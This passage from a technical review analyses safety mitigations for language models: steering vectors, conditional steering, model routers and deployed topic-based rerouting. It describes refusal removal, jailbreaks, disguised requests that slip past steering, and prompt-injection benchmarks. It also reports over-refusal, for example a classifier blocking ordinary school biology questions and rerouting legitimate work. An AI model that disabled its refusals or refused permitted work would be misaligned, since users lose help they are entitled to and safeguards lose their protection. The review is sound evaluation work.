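The Japanese effect was not significant in either new model, and Fukui concludes that the reversal is specific to Llama. That conclusion also needs an interaction test. By a rough calculation, Llama's Japanese effect differs from GPT-4o-mini's by about 2.1 standard errors and from Qwen's by about 1.6, so it is uncertain whether the effect differs between models. The instruction also did not increase protective statements by the planned 20% in either new model.

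All the Japanese characters received their instruction in English, and Fukui concedes that mixing languages might explain the result. Giving the same instruction in Japanese would test this. Using a neutral English text of the same length would also test it, by showing whether any long English passage changes how the Japanese characters behave.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied safety training instead of instructions. They compared four open-weight models with copies that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. Both versions of each model answered 300 safe but alarming-looking requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another model judged which answer was more useful. Native speakers of three of the languages agreed with that model about nine times in ten, excluding cases where either called a tie.

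| Model | Altered copy's win rate, English | Average of other languages | Gap | Gap for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Non-English users were worse affected in only two of the four models, although the abstract says this happens "consistently". In Qwen3, English users were worse affected. Yoon and colleagues report these gaps without a formal interaction test. With 300 requests per language, each win rate has a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points, so the three larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

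For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the copy with refusals removed won less than half the time in every language, so the safety-trained model was usually more useful. Its advantage was smaller outside English. Part of that advantage may exist because removing the refusals damaged the copy, since Gemma's altered copy also scored nearly 4 points lower on general tests.

To test this possibility, Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary requests that shouldn't trigger any safety behaviour, which are a good control for the same reason as an inert rewording. The gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5, so most of it does seem to come from safety behaviour. They also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with safety examples and one without. The negative effect was again larger in English, at 57.9% against 41.6% in other languages.

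Their explanation for Qwen3 is that its safety training hardly takes effect outside English, but their other results barely support this. The safety-trained model gave unsafe answers to 7% of harmful requests in English and between 3% and 10% in the other languages, while the altered copy did so for at least 75% in every language. Whatever the reason, a developer can't infer from one model which languages another will handle badly.

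### A steering vector for each harm category

In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to fit a separate mitigation to each type of harm. For each of three categories from a dataset with eleven, they recorded a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless questions and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes should push it towards harmless answers.

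| Model | Category | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Adult content | 70% → 60% | 0.57 → 0.51 | 2.19 → 2.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Hate, harassment, violence | 80% → 65% | 0.66 → 0.28 | 2.21 → 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | Physical harm | 80% → 55% | 0.78 → 0.69 | 2.41 → 2.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 0.54 → 0.65 | 2.45 → 1.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hate, harassment, violence | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
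| Llama 3 8B | Physical harm | 80% → 0% | 1.07 → 0.50 | 2.93 → 1.95 |

The zeros for Llama 3 are less impressive because its coherence scores fell by a third or more, and a model that writes nonsense can't give harmful help. The results also come from whichever layer of the model gave the largest reduction, so they are likely to overstate the effect (the winner's curse). Judging by the percentages, each category probably had about 40 test questions, so the differences between Llama 2's three categories could easily be chance.

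These figures can't show whether the categories need different vectors. To find out, a developer would apply each vector to every category and check whether the matching vector works best. If the vector for physical harm works equally well on hate speech, one vector is enough and the classifier is unnecessary.

Later researchers have adapted steering to other purposes. Yoon and colleagues cite *SCANS* (2025), which uses it to reduce needless refusals, and *Soteria* (2025), which steers a model's parameters differently for each language. Separate vectors may not be necessary, however. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal, and Yoon and colleagues used this finding to remove refusals. Yoon and colleagues also cite evidence that the direction is the same across languages. But Joad and colleagues argued in 2026 that refusal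 involves more than one direction, which would leave more room for category-specific steering.

### Test requests and real ones

Running the same requests with and without a mitigation gives good evidence of how its effect varies within that set, but doesn't show that the researchers chose the right categories. Maiorano covered five of the ten threats on a standard list because the test programs could imitate defences against those five. Fukui's languages differ in script, training data, culture and translation quality, and any of these might cause the variation. Grouping the languages by amount of training text matched whether scores rose or fell for only 10 of the 16. As with smoking history in IPASS, a category can partly track a difference that something else causes.

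A test set also does not show how often each type occurs in use, or whether real requests of that type resemble the test ones. Yoon and colleagues translated their requests from English benchmarks. Native speakers confirmed that the Korean and Chinese versions kept the original meaning, so the comparison between languages is fair. But the requests were originally written in English, and Korean users may ask about different things, disguise harmful requests in different ways, and switch to English after a refusal.

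## Benchmark tests of rules against one fixed choice

Even when mitigations work differently on different types of request, a rule that chooses by type still has to beat the best fixed choice on new requests. The simplest rules use one mitigation and decide for each request whether to apply it.

### Steering with a switch

The steering vectors in the previous section acted on every request. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a switch made of a condition vector and a threshold. They call the steering vector the behaviour vector.

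The behaviour vector makes the model refuse. Lee and colleagues found it by adding typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers to each of 100 ordinary instructions and recording the model's activations on those openings. They then calculated the direction in which the activations varied most, which mainly reflects the difference between refusing and complying.

Lee and colleagues calculated the condition vector the same way, but from requests instead of answers. They used 4,050 machine-written harmful requests, 90 in each of 45 categories, and the same number of harmless ones.

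When a new request arrives, the system measures how closely the activations in one layer line up with the condition vector and compares the result with the threshold. It then changes the activations h to

h′ = h + f × α × v

where v is the behaviour vector and α is the strength of the steering. The switch, f, is 1 if the request falls on the harmful side of the threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over the training requests finds the layer and threshold that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

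Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates before and after they added conditional steering, with the rates of two safety-trained models for reference.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
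| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 76.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, no steering | 88.4% | 3.0% |

If both kinds of failure count equally, the break-even reasoning from the theory section implies that conditional steering beats leaving these three models alone once harmful requests make up about 2% to 5% of the total. It also beats steering every request, which made the models refuse harmless requests too. A developer who is free to change models has another fixed choice, Llama 2 Chat, which did about as well without steering as these models did with conditional steering.

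The test was also fairly easy. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, rather than safe questions that look alarming. The harmful requests came from the same 45 categories as the training requests, so the results don't show how the switch handles a new kind of harm.

Lee and colleagues did test new categories with the reverse rule, which refuses everything *except* one topic. They built rules of this kind from five topics, and the rules still worked on gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. A rule that allowed only hate speech blocked other topics better than one that allowed only legal opinions, probably because hate speech is less like the other topics. These results are weak evidence that the ordinary rule would also work on new categories. A request unlike anything in training tends to fall outside the permitted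 topic, so the reverse rule refuses it, but the ordinary rule may not recognise it as harmful and would then let it through.

### Steering gated by a classifier

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Phi-3 Mini toward refusal on every request, with no rule for switching the steering on or off. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given word. They looked at which features were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, chose one that raised refusals, and held it at a high value. The table shows the results on Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests that includes many disguised ones, and on the MMLU exam questions.

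| Mitigation | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% |
| Moderate steering | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Strong steering | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals, so refusals don't explain the drop in exam accuracy. Holding a philosophy-related feature at a high value could reduce accuracy even more, so the drop seems to come from this kind of steering rather than from safety itself.

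A prompt classifier could decide when to steer. If it had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and its errors were unrelated to how the model would respond, then strongly steering only flagged requests would make the model refuse 58.3 + 0.8 × 37.7 = 88% of unsafe requests and 6.0 + 0.2 × 62.3 = 18% of safe ones. The refusal rate on unsafe requests would be 19 percentage points higher than with the system prompt, and the rate on safe requests would be about the same.

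The developer could also refuse every flagged request outright, without steering. With the same classifier, that would refuse 92% of unsafe requests and 25% of safe ones, so most of the benefit of gated steering comes from the classifier. Steering makes more sense for borderline requests, where the classifier is unsure and an outright refusal would often be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues give this use as an example.

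### A matrix in place of the switch

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the on-off switch with a matrix, Δ. It changes the activations h to h′ = h + λΔh, where λ is the strength. Δ is meant to make Δh almost zero on harmless requests and almost equal to the refusal direction, r, on harmful ones.

Sheng and colleagues first find directions in which activations from harmless requests have no component. They put the activations from many harmless requests into the columns of a matrix H. The vectors x for which xᵀH = 0 form the null space of H, and the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero span it. They use these eigenvectors to build a matrix P that projects an activation h onto the null space, so Ph = 0 for every harmless request in the sample. They then fit another matrix, M, by regularised least squares so that MPh is close to r for harmful requests. The final matrix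 is Δ = MP.

Suppose activations consisted of only three numbers and the third was always zero for harmless requests. P would then set the first two numbers to zero and keep the third. Activations of (5, 2, 0) from a harmless request would become (0, 0, 0), so the request would receive no steering. Activations of (5, 2, 3) from a harmful request would become (0, 0, 3), which M could turn into a push towards refusal.

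Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer produced refusals more reliably than earlier steering methods across many jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and largely preserved the model's general abilities. They criticise conditional steering for lacking a theoretical basis, but their own guarantee covers only the harmless requests in the sample and any whose activations are combinations of those. A new kind of harmless request might have a non-zero third number, in which case the method would steer it. A harmful request disguised well enough to keep that number at zero would get no steering. A developer can't work out from the algebra how often either happens, so this method also needs a test on new categories.

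### Which fixed choice to compare with

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, ran a test of this kind on routers that choose between models. They used HELM Safety, a public release that includes the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. A response counted as harmful if either of two AI judges labeled it harmful. For each request, the router predicted how likely each model was to respond harmfully and chose the model with the lowest predicted risk. Bhatti and Vaddina trained it on some categories and tested it on the others, in five rounds that together covered every category. They did this with random pools of two, three and five models and with all 44.

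The table compares the share of harmful responses from the router with that from two fixed choices. One is the model with the least harm on the *training* requests, which a developer could have chosen. The other is the model with the least harm on the *test* requests, which nobody could have identified in advance.

| | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 44 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
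| Fixed model chosen on training requests | 23.0% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Fixed model chosen on test requests | 18.7% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |

The router is 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points worse than the model chosen on test requests, but 0.7 to 3.1 points better than the model chosen on training requests. Whether routing appears to work therefore depends on which comparison a paper reports.

Suppose a developer has a strict and a careful prompt and only fraud requests to train on. The strict prompt fails on 30% of fraud requests and the careful one on 10%, so the developer picks the careful prompt. A router trained on the same requests will probably pick it too. The test requests are all about weapons, where the failure rates are reversed. If the router does pick the careful prompt, it will fail on 30% of them, the same as the developer's fixed choice. But if a researcher uses the test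 results to pick the strict prompt as the best fixed choice, the router will appear 20 points worse. This comparison is unfair because the researcher used the test results to select the fixed prompt but not to train the router.

With all 44 models, the bias makes the comparison meaningless. In every round, at least one model gave no harmful responses to the test requests, so even a perfect router could only have tied with the model chosen in hindsight.

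This is a form of the winner's curse, but chance explains only a small part of it. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and test data, choosing the fixed model in hindsight lowered its harm by only 0.3 to 3.0 points. With whole categories held out, it lowered harm by 4.5 to 11.3 points, because the best model for the training categories was often a poor choice for the held-out ones.

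Bhatti and Vaddina credit Shihab and colleagues with proving that the bias always favours the fixed choice. They also point out that LLMRouterBench, a large benchmark for comparing routers, picks its "Best Single" model in hindsight. This did no harm with the benchmark's full pool of 20 models, because the same model was best in the training and test data. Copying the practice would be less safe in a test with new kinds of request.

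### How much of the gain came from routing

A gain of up to 3.1 points over a realistic fixed choice still sounds like a modest success for routing. However, the router had a setting that let it ignore the request. It scored each model by

λ × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − λ) × (the model's average predicted harm)

and Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on the training categories. At λ = 1 the router relies entirely on the request in front of it. At λ = 0 every request gets the same scores, so the router sends them all to one model. With held-out categories, tuning nearly always picked zero. The router used more than one model within a test round in only 0.5% of the two-model pools, and never in the larger ones.

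A rule that picked the fixed model with the lowest average predicted harm achieved 98% of the router's gain with two models, and all of it with three, five or 44. So the comparison was in effect between two ways of choosing a fixed model, by predicted harm or by observed harm. The typical difference between them was zero. With all 44 models, the two methods picked different models in only two of the five rounds, and the whole 3.1-point gain came from those two rounds.

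The router stopped using the content of requests because its predictions became much less accurate on new categories. Bhatti and Vaddina measured accuracy by the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gives a higher risk to a request that made a model respond harmfully than to one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The average AUROC was 0.856 with random splits but 0.651 when the categories were new. With random splits, the predictor can learn which categories each model handles badly, which doesn't help with categories missing from its training data.

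Replacing the word-count features with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters raised the AUROC on new categories slightly, to 0.690. This was barely above the 0.684 that a router with all 44 models needed in simulations to match the realistic fixed choice when it relied fully on its predictions.

With random splits, however, the router did send different requests to different models, and it beat even the fixed model chosen in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Routing may therefore help a company whose users keep asking the same kinds of question, but a developer mainly worried about new attacks has much less reason to expect a gain.

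### How far these results extend

The direction of the comparator bias is certain, but its size varies with the data and the way responses are judged. Bhatti and Vaddina measured it on seven safety datasets, with two models at a time. It was large on the HELM requests and below one percentage point on the other six datasets. The HELM result depended heavily on 100 requests for copyrighted text. Without them, the difference between held-out categories and random splits fell from 4.1 points to 1.1. With all 44 models, the bias was 11.3 points when either judge could label a response harmful, but only 1.2 points when the GPT judge decided alone.

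The outcome also counts only harm. The model with the least harm in the full pool refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. As in the running example, sorting might help more if the outcome counted needless refusals too.

Bhatti and Vaddina also studied AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with software tools and an attacker hides instructions in the tools' output. Even a perfect router would have lowered harm by only one or two points, because one model already failed on just 0.2% of tasks. The router also has to choose a model before the hidden instructions arrive, so it can't react to them. Only one of the 15 attack types had enough data for this comparison. Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that AgentDojo therefore can't show how much routing would help among models with different weaknesses.

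All of these routers chose between models. The strongest defence on AgentDojo cut harm on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%, a result more relevant to a developer choosing between mitigations. Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that defences affect harm more than model choice does, and that routers should choose between pairs of a model and a defence. The second conclusion seems right, but the first is too broad, because replacing GPT-4o with the safest model would apparently have reduced harm even more than the defence did. The first conclusion holds only among models that are already fairly safe, where switching models can reduce harm only a little further.

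A result about cascades, which try a cheap model first and pass some requests to a better one, fits the same pattern. Thirteen cascades matched or beat the alternatives on harm at the same planned budget while maintaining task performance. In 12 of them, the saving came from the cheap model rather than from passing requests on.

### Checking whether there is anything to route on

Before building a router, a developer can check whether routing could work at all. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, propose an audit for this. It starts from a table of every model's score on every request. The headroom is the average score from picking the best model for each request, minus the average score of the best single model. The audit also counts how many models tie for the best score on each request, because choosing between tied models doesn't change the score.

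Lu and colleagues applied the audit to 66 models on four benchmarks that measure accuracy, not safety. They then trained a simple router and compared it with the fixed model that did best on the training data. The last column shows how much of the headroom the router captured. A negative figure means it did worse than the fixed model.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Headroom | Models tied for best (median) | Headroom captured |
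|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 72.2% | 20.0 points | 36% | +8% |
| GPQA | 80.3% | 19.3 points | 55% | −14% |
| MMLU-Pro | 90.3% | 9.1 points | 76% | −15% |
| IFEval | 95.1% | under 5 points | 88% | −32% |

The router gained on Omni-MATH and lost on GPQA, although the two benchmarks have almost the same headroom. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to ties. One model was uniquely best on only 1.1% of GPQA questions, compared with 8.4% on Omni-MATH, so there was less for a router to learn on GPQA. The gain on Omni-MATH was only about 1.4 points and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09).

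Ties would be common with safety mitigations too. In the running example, if the two prompts fail independently and each is run once, both pass or both fail on about 64% of requests. A developer who trains a classifier to predict "the better prompt" would have to label all those requests arbitrarily. It's better to predict the failure rate under each prompt and compare the two, as Lu and colleagues did with models.

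### Why the best score on each request is too good

The headroom measured in such an audit is usually too large because part of it is luck. Suppose a developer runs each request in the running example once under each prompt and keeps the better result. A request then counts as a failure only if both prompts fail, which happens 3.3% of the time. But perfect sorting by type can only lower the failure rate to 10%. The 6.7-point difference comes from choosing whichever prompt happened to work on that run, which no router can predict.

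Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, analysed this bias for routing between models. Adding requests doesn't shrink it, as it would the winner's curse in a search for subgroups, because the winner is picked separately for each request. Only more runs per request reduce it. With five mitigations that all fail 20% of the time on every request, taking the best score on each request gives an apparent failure rate of 0.03% after one run per mitigation, 6.6% after ten and 13.6% after fifty.

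With 21 models and at most ten runs per question, Fowler and colleagues found that the bias inflated estimates of the best achievable accuracy by up to 8.7%. They corrected it in two ways. The first measures how the estimate falls as runs increase, then extrapolates to unlimited runs. The second fits a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. Both methods are somewhat risky with ten runs, because the extrapolation formula becomes reliable only at about fifty.

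There was still much room for improvement after the correction. Across 16 benchmarks, choosing the best model for each question would have raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues describe this as a 54% reduction in errors, which is the average of the percentage reductions on the separate benchmarks. The average error rate would have fallen by only 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%. The 82% figure in their title also assumes a free and perfect judge that picks the best of several answers. Most of the team works at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

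Even the corrected figure is an upper limit that assumes we know each model's true success rate on each question. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that real routers fall far short of it.

### How much of the headroom is task type

A developer might not need a learned router to capture most of the headroom. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models the same 294 questions, covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. Between two full runs with identical settings, 5.4% of the scores changed.

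To reduce the effect of luck, Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model then failed on 29 questions that some other model could answer. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task recovered 21 of them. Assigning models by language as well as task type recovered two more, which left six questions, or 2% of the total, for a router that looks at each request individually.

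The exact shares are doubtful. Lee chose the best of 14 models for each task type and scored the resulting table on the same questions, so the table's performance is probably overestimated because of the winner's curse. Each task type also came from a single source, so the types might partly reflect how individual datasets word their questions.

Still, the result is consistent with *False Floors*. If most of the useful information is in the type of request, a router should do well on familiar types but have little information to use on new ones. The result also suggests that a developer should compare any learned router with a simple table as well as with the best fixed choice. A table with one mitigation for each type is easier to build, and anyone can read it to see what the system will do. It still needs a classifier to recognise the type and a default for requests that fit none.

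### A positive result on social bias

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* that routing can reduce stereotyped answers to questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might describe a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone, then ask which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Du and colleagues trained a router to pick, from more than 50 open models, the ones most likely to give this neutral answer.

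The router did much better than random choice on two question categories absent from its training, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. On these, 78% to 79% of the models it recommended gave the neutral answer, compared with 39% to 48% of models picked at random. The figure was 91% to 97% on the six categories it was trained on, so accuracy fell on new categories, as in *False Floors*. The new questions had the same format and the same kind of right answer as the old ones, which probably made them easier to handle than a new kind of harmful request.

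The main weakness is that the router was compared with a random model. On questions about age, the bias score was 0.37 with a random model and 0.25 with the router's first choice. As with the medical tests that Kunz and colleagues analysed, beating a random choice is not enough to justify using the router. Du and colleagues list a bias score for each model on its own, and several are much lower than 0.25, such as Qwen2.5 7B's score of 0.058 on age. The two sets of scores may come from different questions, so they don't prove that a fixed model would have beaten the router, but they make the claim for routing hard to accept without a direct comparison.

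The bias score, which equals the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype, adds to the doubt. A model scores zero if it always gives the neutral answer, but also if it never gives it and picks between the two people at random. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 0.025 on age and may well have been picking at random. The share of neutral answers would be a better outcome to use when choosing the fixed model.

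Du and colleagues got their best results by having several models discuss each question. Committees of seven models chosen by the router scored 0.10 on age. Committees of three scored 0.12 when the router chose the models and 0.17 when they were chosen at random. Most of the improvement over a single random model therefore came from the discussion, which a developer could use on every request without a router.

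## Deployed systems that route by detected topic

Anthropic and OpenAI both send some requests to a different model when a classifier detects a risky topic. Their published figures draw on far more conversations than any benchmark, but most measure how often a router acts or compare one model version with the next.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Classifiers check each request for three topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flags the request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

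At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate was much higher for some users, because Anthropic made the biology classifier broad enough to catch most biology and chemistry requests. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that the system would reroute some legitimate work.

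*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, gives a rough idea of how broad the classifier was. Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on maths, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test's headline finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions on each, the difference could be chance (p = 0.10).

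Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the extra blocking as a safety margin. The classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and so that a minor jailbreak reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. Such a margin can be reasonable even if most flags are wrong. If helping one weapon-builder is as bad as giving a thousand students a weaker answer, then by the break-even condition from the theory section, the margin is justified as long as at least about one flag in a thousand is right.

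According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers that assign the label read files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's latest message. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user changes it back. One false positive can therefore affect many later answers, so a developer evaluating this router should count whole conversations as well as single requests.

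### A flagged group that keeps changing

Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since launch. It suspended access to Fable 5 in June, after Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

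The biology classifier changed in the other direction in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or lab results now reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

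This figure doesn't show whether the classifier got better at catching dangerous requests, since turning the classifier off would have cut fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity.

Retraining also changes which requests are flagged. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150, including the same 100. Suppose also that a fallback lowers bad responses by 30 percentage points on dangerous requests and raises them by 20 points on harmless ones, as the strict prompt does in the running example.

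| | Flagged requests | Dangerous share | Average effect of a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 1,000 | 10% | +15 points |
| New classifier | 150 | 67% | −13 points |

The average effect goes from harmful to helpful, although the effect on each request does not change. A developer who compared flagged requests before and after the update would be comparing two different subgroups. It would be better to run both classifiers on the same saved requests and look separately at those that only the old classifier flags, since these are the requests whose treatment changed. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to find false positives, so it could do this for many requests.

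The fallback model for biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August. A before-and-after comparison would therefore combine the effects of a change in the group and a change in the treatment.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. In June, Anthropic had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests it meant to block, so flagging the same request could be correct in June but a false positive in September.

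The announcement also describes the 85% figure as a fall in flags on *harmless* elementary biology and medical questions, whereas the August post applied it to all biology fallbacks. The two descriptions are not equivalent, since in the example above an 85% fall in all fallbacks is a 94% fall in harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the figure for medical and biology questions in general. It also quotes the founder of a routing company, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. If such users leave, the mix of requests changes again.

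In the system card for Fable 5.1, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Routing has also spread to other models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 now sends dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, and the company is starting to consider how much it trusts an account. Two people could then send identical requests and get different models.

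Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same basic arrangement. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

One published comparison comes close to measuring how much routing lowers performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 60.9%. The difference in safeguards therefore seems to lower Fable's score by about five points on these tasks, although chance may explain some of that. The comparison doesn't measure the harm that the safeguards prevent.

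### Testers who could not evaluate the model

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes several organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused or rerouted their questions. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and published a blended score. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

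Scores depended heavily on how testers treated refused questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 apparently supplied about 38 of the 93 points, so neither score measures how well Fable 5 answers science questions.

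Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap doesn't measure the effect of switching, because the two groups contained different tasks, which may have differed in difficulty.

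Outsiders could run Opus 4.8 on every question, but Fable 5 only on those the classifiers let through. They could measure what users receive, which is useful to a customer. They couldn't estimate the effect of routing on flagged requests, because they never saw Fable 5's answers to them. (The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to run its verified tests, but its objection was to Anthropic keeping its private questions for 30 days.)

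### ChatGPT and conversations showing distress

OpenAI instead uses routing to give some users a *more* careful model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), it announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

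In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) confirmed that the company had begun rerouting sensitive conversations. It also estimated how common three kinds of conversation were and how much responses had improved.

| Signs of | Users per week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
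| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

None of these reductions shows the effect of routing alone, because they all come from comparing different models or versions. The figures for real traffic are relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, and the clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of the default model with its 3 October replacement. OpenAI was also expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks, so the reductions measured in real traffic may reflect several changes.

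A better default model can make routing less useful. Suppose the old default responds badly to 20% of distressed users and the reasoning model to 5%. Routing then prevents 15 bad responses per 100 such users. If an update cuts the default's failures by 65%, to 7%, routing prevents only two. The reported improvements may therefore have made routing almost unnecessary. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the current default with the reasoning model on the same flagged conversations.

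Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings. If each response has one correct rating, and clinicians make errors independently and at the same rate, each clinician is correct 82% to 87% of the time. By the same reasoning as for imperfect judges, the measured difference between two models would then be roughly a quarter to a third too small. But some disagreements may reflect different views of good care, in which case there may be no single correct rating.

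OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to later ones. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where users might harm others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. The notes also change which messages are flagged, since something the user wrote in an earlier conversation may make an ordinary-looking message count as a warning sign.

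### A detector for one message in 10,000

OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, a million messages contain 100 true cases. A detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 99 of them and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 messages. Only about 1% of its 10,098 flags would be correct.

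| Signs of | Flags that are right, 99% specificity | Flags that are right, 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 2.9% | 23% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4.7% | 33% |

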